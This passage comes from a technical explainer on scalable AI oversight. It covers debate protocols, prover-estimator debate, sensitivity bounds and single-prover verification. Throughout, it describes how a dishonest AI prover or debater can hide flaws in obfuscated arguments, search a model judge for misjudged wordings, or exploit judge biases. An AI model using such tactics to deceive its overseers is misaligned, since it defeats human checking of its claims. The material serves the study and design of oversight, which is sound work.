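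An artificial example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 studies, the expert's verdicts are random, and the prover has to say whether the number of sound studies is even. Changing any one verdict changes the answer. A lying prover picks one study at random, pretends the expert gave the opposite verdict on it, and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that were true.

If the expert had really given that verdict, the liar's answer would be true, and completeness would require the verifier to accept it. The verifier can distinguish the two cases only by asking about that study. It can't tell from the messages which study that is, because the altered list of verdicts looks as random as the real one. If it asks about ten studies, the chance that they include the right one is 1%. A protocol that always accepts true claims would therefore accept this false one 99% of the time.

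This liar doesn't need much computing power or a clever argument. An obfuscated argument has the same weakness, since one wrong step among many decides the outcome and nothing distinguishes it from the others. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming a robust computation, whose output doesn't change when a small fraction of the answers are wrong.

The theorem by Barbara and colleagues rules out only a method that works for every possible oracle. A person's verdicts aren't random, and a protocol might exploit their patterns. For example, an expert who rejects one trial for lacking a control group will probably reject others for the same reason. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about debate. They proved a lower bound on the resources it needs that holds only if human judgment is a black box, and they argue that further progress on debate protocols will require relaxing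 this assumption.

### Signed answers

Another way around the impossibility is to change the oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an oracle that digitally signs each answer. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the answer is genuine without asking the oracle again.

Checking a signature is ordinary arithmetic, so the prover can collect signed answers and prove that it holds genuine answers that lead to the result. That statement involves no call to the oracle, so the methods for short reading apply again. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation with an oracle, if there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The approach requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation.

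Their main concern was privacy. A company that has designed a drug might want to prove that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure. They proved that without signatures, no protocol can guarantee this for every computation, even if the verifier is allowed to run for as long as the full computation takes. Adding a second debater doesn't help. A verifier that must ask the laboratory about the molecule has to know what the molecule is.

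Signatures shift the trust to whoever holds the signing key, such as the physician who gives an opinion or the laboratory that runs a chemical test. A signature certifies what the oracle answered, not that the answer is correct, so a physician's signed opinion can still be wrong.

Another drawback for supervising AI is that requiring signed answers saves the verifier's time but not the expert's. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters predict most of the person's answers, but a prediction has no signature, so it can't replace a signed answer. If the caffeine review covers 1,000 studies, the expert has to judge and sign all 1,000 before the prover can start. The method therefore suits databases and software, which answer quickly, better than it suits people.

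### One oracle for people and one for machines

Obfuscated arguments don't necessarily return when a step needs an answer from an outside expert. Doubly-efficient debate still works if the debaters can predict every answer the expert would give, because an honest debater can then find a dishonest opponent's wrong prediction.

The problem arises when the debaters have to rely on their own intuition. Brown-Cohen and Irving represent this with two oracles, one for human judgment and one for the heuristics that an AI system has learned in training. Both can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The machine oracle gives the same answer as the human oracle whenever that answer is "yes" or "no", and it can also answer some questions that the human oracle can't. A program can replace any question to the machine oracle with a longer series of steps that a person can judge.

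Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that rely on the machine oracle, and each takes 1,000 human-judgeable steps to unpack. Writing everything out would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, one debater writes the 1,000-step version, the opponent disputes one step, and the debater unpacks only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. With four such levels, the debate would take 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

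The liar can write "yes" or "no" where the machine oracle would return "I don't know". Suppose all 1,000 steps are of this kind and the liar has given one wrong answer, without knowing which. Querying the oracle doesn't help the opponent decide which step to dispute. The only sure way to find the error is to unpack all 1,000 steps, so the recursion saves no work.

The dispute over RSA-2048 fits this pattern. The liar divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that the machine oracle finds no factor in any of them, though it would answer "I don't know" for each one.

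One objection is that every machine heuristic should have a version that people can judge. Human judgment and machine intuition are both computations, and by a widely held thesis in computer science, one can imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this, but point out that even a polynomial slowdown can be too large to be practical. A model may have condensed all its training data into a quick heuristic, and the version a person could judge might be as long as the data.

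A proof checker helps if the unpacked steps are formal, but not if the unpacked argument is too long to write out or ends in questions for the human oracle.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also looked for a way to expose a debater who only pretends to know the answer. In the factoring case, the opponent can choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the factors of the product. Since the opponent already knows the factors, it can prove a false reply wrong. This works only if the test question looks just like the real one and the opponent can create it together with its answer.

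That isn't always possible. Some puzzles require adding to a given text so that the hash of the whole meets a strict condition. Creating such a puzzle together with its solution, for a text that looks random, is as hard as solving one. A commenter raised the simpler problem that the fresh copy can say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer should count against the liar only if the two questions are equally hard, and that nobody had found a useful way to make this precise.

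### A trained model as the judge

A model trained to imitate human verdicts seems to avoid the problem. Irving and colleagues expected such models to judge most debates. Unlike a person, a model is a program. Anyone with a copy can read its weights, the numbers set by training, and it computes each verdict through a long series of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. A cryptographer can write this computation as a circuit, so the model needn't be an oracle.

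Proofs about such runs already exist. Chiesa and colleagues cite systems that prove what neural networks, from image classifiers to large language models, computed, and others that prove how a model was trained. Two parties who disagree about a run could also settle the disagreement by bisection.

Suppose a trained judge rules that a caffeine study has no clear flaw. A proof of the run shows that a network with certain weights, given the text of the study, produced that verdict. This protects against an operator who secretly uses a cheaper model or edits the result. It doesn't show that the study is sound, or that an expert would agree. Brown-Cohen and Irving make the same point about a language model that does the whole review by predicting expert opinions. It is unclear why anyone should trust the result without checking the predictions, and having people check them all would be too expensive.

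This is a more severe form of the problem with specifications. If the model's verdict settles whether a flaw is clear, its weights define "clear flaw". A reviewer can read 5,600 lines of definitions about finite groups in a week or two, but nobody can read billions of weights that way and conclude that they match what an expert means by "clear flaw".

Open weights also help a liar, who can try out different wordings in private. Suppose the judge gives a wrong verdict on one wording in 10,000. A liar who tries a million can expect to find about a hundred that work. The honest debater can search too, and may show that the verdict flips when a sentence changes. But then someone other than the model has to decide which verdict is right.

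Still, replacing the person with a program changes the theory. The impossibility result and the lower bound for debate both assume a judge whose internals nobody can inspect. If the judge is a trained model, a prover could try to prove theorems about it, for example that no rewording of a certain kind changes its verdict. Such a theorem would make a dishonest prover's search harder, but it would not establish whether the original verdict was right.

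### Which steps a program can compute from the inside

On both views, if every step of an argument follows from what is already written down, a machine verifier can check all of it, or a small random part of a redundant version, and a hidden flaw gives the liar no advantage. The views differ on how many of the arguments that matter are like this or could be put in this form.

In the caffeine review, a program can already check the statistics. It could also check the literature search if the researcher fixes a copy of the database in advance and publishes its hash, so that a prover can show what the copy contains. The researcher could replace "clear methodological flaws" with a written checklist that a program can apply. An expert would then have to judge one checklist instead of 1,000 studies. But the checklist will misjudge some studies, and a liar will look for those. No program can work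 out from the text whether the students in a trial actually took the caffeine. A signed laboratory record would help only as far as the laboratory is trustworthy.

A few outside answers cause no problem, because the verifier can request them. If there are many but the debaters can predict them, an honest opponent can find the wrong one. Obfuscated arguments return when there are too many answers to request, the conclusion depends on nearly every one, and neither debater can tell which is wrong. An honest debater can then only estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

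## Prover-estimator debate: putting probabilities on steps nobody can check

In ordinary recursive debate, the honest opponent has to pick the subclaim that is wrong, which it can't do against an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, it only has to make that estimate, by saying how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debater who made the argument must then say which of these probabilities is off, and in which direction. If neither side can locate the flaw, a dishonest debater can't do this.

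Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It was the first recursive protocol designed to withstand obfuscation when the judge is an oracle.

### One round

The prover makes and defends a claim, and the estimator assigns probabilities. In a small version of the caffeine review, both sides agree to accept that caffeine improves learning if at least four of seven studies are sound and support it. Six studies meet both conditions, so the claim is true.

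The prover first gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, here one for each study.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to fail together.
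4. These imply a new probability for the current claim. The prover gains points if it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim and keeps the probability the estimator gave it.

The points equal the round's stake times the difference between the probability the estimator first gave a claim and the probability implied by its figures for the subclaims. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator first gave 20% and its figures for the studies imply 70%, a prover that said "too low" gains half the stake. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the implied probability. In the actual protocol, a trusted source of randomness draws a true-or-false answer for every subclaim from the estimator's probabilities, so the scores come out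 this way only on average.

### Why the stakes grow

Suppose a dishonest estimator gives a 20% probability to a claim that is certainly true. The claim is false only if at least three of the six good studies are wrong, so to stay consistent, the estimator must also give low probabilities to some of those studies. If there is an 80% chance that at least three are wrong, the six studies' chances of being wrong add up to at least 240%, an average of 40% each. At least one study's probability is therefore off by 40 points or more, and an honest prover who knows that the study is sound moves the debate to it.

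So the error can halve with each split even though the estimator stays consistent. If the stakes were equal in every round, the estimator could lie at the top and let the error shrink further down. The protocol prevents this by doubling the stake every round. Suppose each study in turn rests on seven checks, six of which support it, and the judge can decide a single check.

| When the estimator's lie ends | Error at that point | Stake | Prover's gain |
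|---|---|---|---|
| It is honest about the studies | 80 points | ¼ | 0.2 |
| It is honest about the checks within a study | 40 points | ½ | 0.2 |
| The judge decides a check | 20 points | 1 | 0.2 |

The estimator loses the same amount for lying wherever the lie ends. It can win a little in the first round by making the studies look even worse than its opening figure implied. If the studies imply 0% instead of 20%, the prover loses 0.05. But the error for some study is then at least 50 points, so the estimator loses 0.25 in the next round.

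The estimator's only reason to lie is to reduce the prover's opening bonus, which comes out of the estimator's own score. Before the first round, the protocol draws a true-or-false answer using the estimator's first probability, and the prover gets ⅛ of a point if the draw matches its own answer. An honest estimator says 100% and loses the full 0.125. Saying 20% cuts that loss to 0.025 on average, which saves 0.1, but the estimator then loses 0.2, so it does better by telling the truth.

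### A flaw that neither side can find

Now suppose the prover is dishonest. It splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, and neither side knows which.

The estimator knows that the main claim is false, so it gives it a probability of 0% and the prover gets no bonus. It also says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. These estimates imply 0% for the main claim, so they are consistent and the prover gains nothing.

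The prover must now pick a subclaim and bet against its 90%. If it says "too low", it is right nine times in ten and gains a tenth of the stake. One time in ten it has picked the false subclaim, and it loses nine tenths. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting "too high" reverses the signs and also averages zero. The prover can hide the flaw again by splitting the chosen subclaim into ten parts. But each part then has only a 1% chance of being false, and the estimator's figures are usually off by one percentage point. With *q* subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the usual error at 1/*q* after one split and 1/*q*² after two.

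In an ordinary recursive debate, an opponent with the same knowledge would have to guess which subclaim is false each time, and would guess right three times in a row in only one debate out of a thousand. The intervals in the factoring dispute can be handled the same way, with a probability for each.

The prover can gain only from information the estimator lacks. If that information showed that the seventh subclaim was false, the prover could challenge the estimator's 90% as too high and win nine tenths of the stake for exposing its own mistake. A commenter called Gurkenglas raised this case under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post announcing the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. He thought a prover couldn't hide a flaw from a similar model that could read its thoughts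 or its context. The guarantee would fail if the prover were much stronger than the estimator.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for all provers. Let *d* be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ be the argument's sensitivity, the largest factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow in the conclusion. In the caffeine review, *d* and ρ are both 2. Scores are averages over the protocol's random draws.

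- **Completeness:** if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument has sensitivity at most ρ, it scores at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average score to at most (share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

In the caffeine review, the first number is 1/2³, or 0.125, the same as the opening bonus. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can score at most 0.075 (60% of 0.125) plus η. Developers can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator.

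Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, one whose sensitivity stays within the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If a subject has no stable arguments, the prover's score stays below a known threshold, so developers can see that training has failed.

The theorem depends on the order of play. The prover's strategy is fixed first, and an estimator is then chosen to suit it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. Developers could imitate this by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. If 1% of questions have no stable argument, another 1% contain subclaims the prover can't answer, and training gets close enough to such an equilibrium, the prover answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

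That figure is an average over the training questions. It doesn't guarantee that the verdict on any particular question is correct, or that a single estimator can beat every prover. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol for the same class of problems that provides both guarantees.

### What the estimator costs

The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one through repeated correction. The estimator starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Each correction then adjusts its probabilities for one pattern that the prover could use to tell them from the truth. For example, the prover may be able to recognise a group of studies that are flawed more often than the estimator predicts. A standard result about online gradient descent, an optimisation method that makes many small adjustments, limits how many corrections are needed. After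 the last one, the prover can gain almost nothing by betting against the estimator's probabilities.

Nobody can run this procedure in practice because every correction requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to produce it some other way.

Up to a constant factor, its size is

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²

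where *n* is the length of the question. The formula counts elementary operations, any of which may consult the prover. The exponential factor arises because the estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. Seven studies have 128 combinations, and 2²¹ is about two million. With 20 studies, the factor is about 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore works only if the prover splits each claim into a small, fixed number of parts.

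Even the caffeine review seems to require a lot of computation. If η is 5% of an honest prover's score, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion times *n*, but the tree has only 49 leaves, so it would be more sensible for the judge to check them all. The protocol can save work only in much deeper trees, because each further level multiplies the number of leaves by seven but the estimator's size by little more than four.

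The formula is an upper bound, so a real estimator might be far smaller. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether any factors in the formula can be removed or proved necessary. It also includes the problem of designing protocols in which the estimator needs less computing power relative to the prover. The institute suspects that no procedure is faster in general than the exponential-time one, but nobody has proved this.

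### True arguments that lose

Under the stability requirement, if every subclaim's probability is within a small distance ε of the truth, the conclusion's probability must be within ρε of the truth. An argument that relies on a majority of six to one meets this with ρ = 2, while one that needs all seven of its subclaims has ρ = 7.

Suppose an honest prover gives such an argument while the stakes still only double. All seven subclaims are true, and each rests on seven further claims that are also all true. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The conclusion then looks certainly false, although each subclaim's probability is off by only 14 points. After another split, the error is only 2 points. The prover gets 0.02 from the judge's verdict but has lost the bonus of 0.125.

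The estimator's figures have the same form as those an honest estimator gives against an obfuscated argument. The obfuscating liar ends up with about zero and the honest prover with 0.02, a gap that would be too small to notice in a larger argument.

Developers could allow for more sensitive arguments by multiplying the stakes by seven each round. But the guaranteed score for honesty would then fall from 1/8 to 1/343, and η would have to shrink with it. For an argument with a thousand necessary subclaims, split only once, the guaranteed score would be one in a million. Training would have to detect a score that small among much larger random gains and losses.

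This excludes most long chains of reasoning. The natural way to split a computation is into two halves, both of which must be right. Each split has ρ = 2, and a computation of a million steps needs 20 splits, so an honest prover would be guaranteed only about one two-millionth of a point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the requirement is reasonable for claims that rest on fuzzy human judgment, since an argument that a tiny error can overturn isn't reliable there anyway. Scientists who combine many studies already test for this fragility by leaving out one study at a time and checking whether the conclusion changes. In a debate about code, a prover could supply enough tests that the case for the code holds even if some turn out to be weak evidence.

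A prover can also make a delicate argument stable by replacing each judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But safety then depends on the assumption that the evidence is independent. If seven papers share one faulty dataset, a majority may be wrong together. Asking the judge about each paper wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to know where the data came from.

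This approach may not work for some steps. AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to work out what a question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. The theorem assumes everyone knows such parts of an argument, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

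### The error in the first version

The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the third study is sound given the verdicts on the first two. The revision uses marginal probabilities, such as the chance that the third study is sound without assuming any verdicts on the others.

The difference matters when errors are correlated. Suppose an estimator assigns a 2% probability to all the caffeine studies being worthless, perhaps because of a shared fraud, and otherwise treats the six good ones as sound. Its marginal probability that each good study is sound is off by two points. But its conditional probability that the second is sound, given that the first is worthless, is zero, which is off by 100 points.

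The old definition limited the damage only from estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right, so it didn't cover the estimator in the example. It also required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion, which is plausible if the errors are independent. Independent 2% errors would overturn the majority about once in 6,500 cases. That estimator overturns it in 2% of cases, so the error doesn't shrink.

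Under the new definition, the two-point errors can move the conclusion by at most four points. Errors may now grow, but the stakes grow by the same factor to compensate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the new ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory. The repair also worsened the bound on the estimator's size from a factor of 2^(2*q*) to 2^(3*q*), because the estimator now states its whole table of combinations.

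### Does this change the outlook for obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who described the problem with Christiano in 2020, was impressed by the technical work. But she commented under the forum post that it shouldn't be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

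Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked her why. Perhaps she already knew that obfuscation should threaten only completeness, but he thought the result would still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Or perhaps she thought a proof that a small estimator exists was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The question in the 2020 post was how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the post's examples.

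The example with seven necessary subclaims supports her. The protocol rewards an honest prover for a delicate argument only slightly more than it rewards a dishonest prover for an obfuscated one. It is still better than ignoring every suspicious argument, because it can reward long recursive arguments whose sensitivity is below a specified level. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He said the institute hoped to run more debates between people and build datasets that test for obfuscation, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

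Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that the problem may seldom arise in practice, either because her recipe for obfuscating any claim doesn't work or because honest debaters usually have a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. The other is a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. For example, the proof that a primality test works is delicate, but a debater with the right mathematical concepts would quickly notice a false lemma in it.

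Barnes also said that the stability condition rules out proofs that need every step to be correct. Irving added that stability isn't enough without the other condition, that the prover can answer its subclaims. Otherwise a prover could extend any problem to polynomials, as sum-check does, and there would always be plenty of independent evidence, but it would consist of values the prover can't feasibly compute.

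Pfau proposed finding out how often stable arguments exist by asking questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. A liar could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural. He wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like there.

### A first test with language models

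In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou at Harvard ran what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol with trained models. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Larger language models judged the leaves, with several checks and a majority vote.

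Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, a schedule meant to imitate the order of play in the theorem. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and the debates didn't become reliably truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't find, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

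The experiment is weak evidence for that last claim. Models this small struggle to split a claim sensibly, and in a run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The rewards also differed from those in the theorem. The estimator learned to match the judge's answers as closely as possible, and the prover received a separate reward partly for reaching the right answer, so one side's gain was no longer the other's loss. A test with stronger models and the original rewards would give better evidence.

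### When a program decides the leaves

A machine verifier at the leaves doesn't make an argument less sensitive. If the leaves are single steps of a computation, every step still has to be right, so the protocol gives an honest prover almost no help. Checking every step works better in that case, and so does bisection if the opponent can rerun the computation.

The verifier helps more if the leaves are larger. When a debate splits a proof of a thousand steps into single inferences, the argument has a sensitivity of 1,000. If the prover submits the whole proof as one leaf, a proof checker can decide it exactly, and the steps inside no longer count towards ρ. Developers could therefore use Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. The honest prover would then need a stable argument only for the part that connects the leaves to the conclusion.

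The question at such a leaf must be whether a given proof is valid, not whether the theorem is true, because the lack of a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. The estimator can also run the checker, so it doesn't need to guess once it has a proof. Its probabilities matter when the prover has promised proofs but not yet supplied them, or when there are too many proofs to check.

A machine can check only part of a debate about software. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer can say where. The reviewer can still give low probabilities to claims that the function works, and the prover can answer with tests. A test runner decides each leaf exactly, but people must first agree how many tests, and what kind, the code must pass to be accepted.

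Exact leaves would also remove a weakness of human judges. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined people who rate every negative-sounding claim as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to trigger this bias. The estimator would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict its own earlier figures, losing points either way. Irving answered that such a bias can spoil the result even if people judge every leaf in the tree, so no way of choosing which leaves to check is enough by itself. The bias remains for leaves that only a person can judge, such as whether a study's flaw is serious.

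## How much error an argument can tolerate

The number ρ limits any debate whose judge is a black box, not only prover-estimator debate. It is defined as fractional block sensitivity, which depends only on the subclaims and the rule that combines them into a conclusion.

### Two ways to calculate sensitivity

Suppose a saboteur wants to overturn a conclusion by secretly reversing the answers to some of its subclaims. The saboteur chooses at random which answers to reverse, so that an inspector who checks any one subclaim will probably find nothing wrong. If the conclusion has sensitivity ρ, the saboteur can overturn it every time while reversing each answer with probability at most 1/ρ, and no other way of choosing the answers can lower that maximum.

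Suppose a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims, and the saboteur reverses one at random. Each subclaim then has a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong, and the sensitivity is 99. In general, a conclusion that needs all *n* of its subclaims has sensitivity *n*.

Suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and 66 of them do. The saboteur has to reverse 17 of the 66, which leaves 49, a minority. Each of the 66 is then wrong with probability 17/66, or about 26%, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or 3.9. The sensitivity approaches 4, the figure Li and colleagues use, as the number of papers grows and the two-thirds share stays the same.

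The margin matters as much as the rule:

| Conclusion about 99 papers | Papers in favour | Reversals needed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them support the assumption | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Most of them do | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Most of them do | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most of them do | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

An inspector can also calculate ρ by giving each subclaim a weight, so that the weights in any set of reversals that overturns the conclusion add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ. With 66 papers in favour, each of them gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is again 66/17. Both calculations are linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the strong duality theorem guarantees that they give the same result.

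The inspector can also use the weights to choose which subclaims to check. Suppose the papers all rely on one survey, so the conclusion also requires the survey to be genuine. The survey gets a weight of 1, because reversing that answer alone overturns the conclusion. The 66 papers keep 1/17 each, so the total is 4.9. An inspector who picks subclaims in proportion to their weights checks the survey about one time in five, compared with one time in 67 if every positive answer were equally likely to be picked.

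A formal proof depends on every step, so its sensitivity is the number of steps. Splitting it into halves doesn't help, because the sensitivities of successive splits multiply. A judge therefore has to check every step, as a proof checker does, or get the prover to rewrite the proof in the PCP format. This rewriting works only for formal steps, so it doesn't help with a long chain of human judgments.

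### A debate that samples by weight

Li and colleagues built a debate around these weights in October 2026. Everyone first agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. One debater answers the original question, and each round then has three steps:

1. The debater splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer the debater is defending, the debater loses.
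2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity of the split at those answers. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the debater loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to its weight, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

After *d* rounds the judge answers the last subclaim, and the debater wins if the judge agrees with them.

The opponent never has to know which subclaim is false. To see why the protocol still works, suppose the debater's answer to the current claim is wrong. Some of their answers to the subclaims must then be wrong too, because correct answers would have led the rule to the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong ones would overturn the debater's conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. The opponent therefore picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ, and the debater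 has to defend a falsehood again in the next round. After *d* rounds, the judge catches the lie with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

A debater who breaks a rule along the way loses sooner, which only raises the probability.

In a debate with three rounds, 99 subclaims in each split and a limit of 4, the probability of catching a lie is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest debater who can answer every subclaim always wins, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. With 293 repetitions, the judge answers 293 questions and accepts a lie at most 1% of the time. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If every claim in it needed all 99 of its subclaims, one debate might catch the lie only once in 970,299 times, and repeating the debate enough to catch it reliably would take more work than checking every leaf.

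The new opponent also needs much less computation than the estimator in prover-estimator debate. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, and for 99 papers this factor is about 10⁸⁹. The new opponent only has to count the papers on each side. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues argue that such a game is easier to train on, though their paper is purely theoretical.

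Limiting sensitivity is not enough on its own, as the liar's tree from the recipe for obfuscated arguments shows. Each claim in that tree rests on two subclaims, so every split has a sensitivity of 2 and passes the opponent's check. But with twenty levels, a single debate has only about a one-in-a-million chance of catching the lie. The judge would need millions of debates to tell the tree from an honest one of the same shape. Developers therefore have to limit ρᵈ, which means limiting depth as well as sensitivity. Beth Barnes had made a similar point in a comment on the forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She thought that stability trades off against size, and that what matters is how quickly a judge gains evidence about who is dishonest while exploring the tree.

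### Why a better protocol would need a different judge

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same tree. They considered a very favourable case, in which an honest opponent and the judge work as a team. The team sees the whole tree, questions the debater freely and chooses each leaf to check based on earlier answers. They measured the team's effort only by the number of leaves it checks, *m*.

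If every split in an argument with *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of false leaves overturns the conclusion but changes the chance that a team checking *m* leaves accepts it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a team that wants to be right 99% of the time has to check at least 63 leaves. If every claim needs all 99 of its subclaims, the team has to check about 951,000 of the 970,299 leaves.

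In the proof, the saboteur knows the team's procedure and can work out how often it looks at each leaf. If the saboteur reverses leaves by the random method that defines sensitivity, the team looks at the reversed leaves at most *m*/ρᵈ times on average. Some particular set of reversals must draw no more looks than this average, and the saboteur uses that set.

The bound counts the opponent's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but the opponent has to work through all 970,299 leaves. The bound also assumes that each leaf is a different question, since one answer would otherwise settle several leaves.

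The easiest assumption to challenge is that the team can learn the judge's verdicts only by asking for them. The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids this limit by using the judge program's code. Li and colleagues write that doing the same with a person would essentially require someone to "read the code" behind human judgment, which they find implausible. They see more hope in relaxing the black-box assumption another way, or in using the fact that the opponent can solve the same problems as the debater.

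### Checking a single prover

Debate also requires one of the two AI systems to argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues dropped this requirement in July 2026. To get around the impossibility result for single provers, they restricted themselves to robust computations, which tolerate a fraction ε of wrong oracle answers. Their most efficient protocol works like this:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question it put to the oracle with the answer, and sends the verifier a hash that fixes the list.
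2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, using the listed answers, produces the claimed output. This step needs no oracle, because the answers are already in the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, gets the prover to reveal them and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

Suppose the caffeine review covers 1,000 studies and can tolerate wrong verdicts on 10% of them. The expert then has to judge only 20 studies, chosen at random. If the claimed result is false, more than 100 of the listed verdicts must be wrong, and the expert's sample misses all of them at most 12% of the time. Three runs reduce this chance to about 0.2%.

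Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer who rejects one study may then search a different database, so one changed verdict can lead to hundreds of new questions. Chen and colleagues require the output to be robust in this case too. After each change, the computation continues with whatever questions now follow, and only the deliberate changes count towards ε.

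Another version of the protocol withstands provers with unlimited computing power and uses no cryptography. The prover sends checksums of the list instead of a hash, and these stop it from switching between several nearly correct lists as the verifier asks questions. The verifier has to read more in this version, and the amount grows with the length of the list.

Li and colleagues point out that a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, but low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that tolerance. In the survey example, one wrong answer out of 100 can overturn the conclusion, so the argument tolerates fewer than 1% wrong answers even though its sensitivity is 4.9. Uniform sampling would usually miss the survey, while weighted sampling soon finds it. The debaters can also build the tree of subclaims as they go, whereas the single prover needs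 a complete program fixed from the start. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to write as a program.

### Oracles that are polynomials

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the computation doesn't have to be robust. Suppose the oracle squares any number it receives, modulo 101, and the computation queries it at 3 and then 5. The prover encodes the queries in the polynomial *G*(*z*) = 2*z* + 1, which gives 3 at *z* = 1 and 5 at *z* = 2. The correct answers then lie on *F*(*z*) = (2*z* + 1)², which gives 9 and 25 at the same points.

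A liar who wants the second answer to be 26 has to use a different polynomial for the answers, such as 17*z* − 8. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with those questions and answers. The verifier picks a random *z*, say 10, only after that. *G*(10) is 21, so the verifier asks the oracle about 21 and gets 37. The liar's polynomial gives 61 at *z* = 10, so the verifier rejects.

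The liar's polynomial agrees with the true one at only two of the 101 points, 1 and 78, so the verifier misses the lie about 2% of the time. With the much larger numbers that real systems use, the chance is negligible. The verifier asks the oracle only one question, however long the computation is. But that question is about 21, which the computation never queried, so a human expert can't answer it, though a suitably extended database can.

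### Rewinding the prover

Supervisors can save an AI model's state and restore it later, which they can't do with an ordinary opponent. Cross-examination in debate already uses this ability. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to replace the hash in a single-prover protocol for robust computations.

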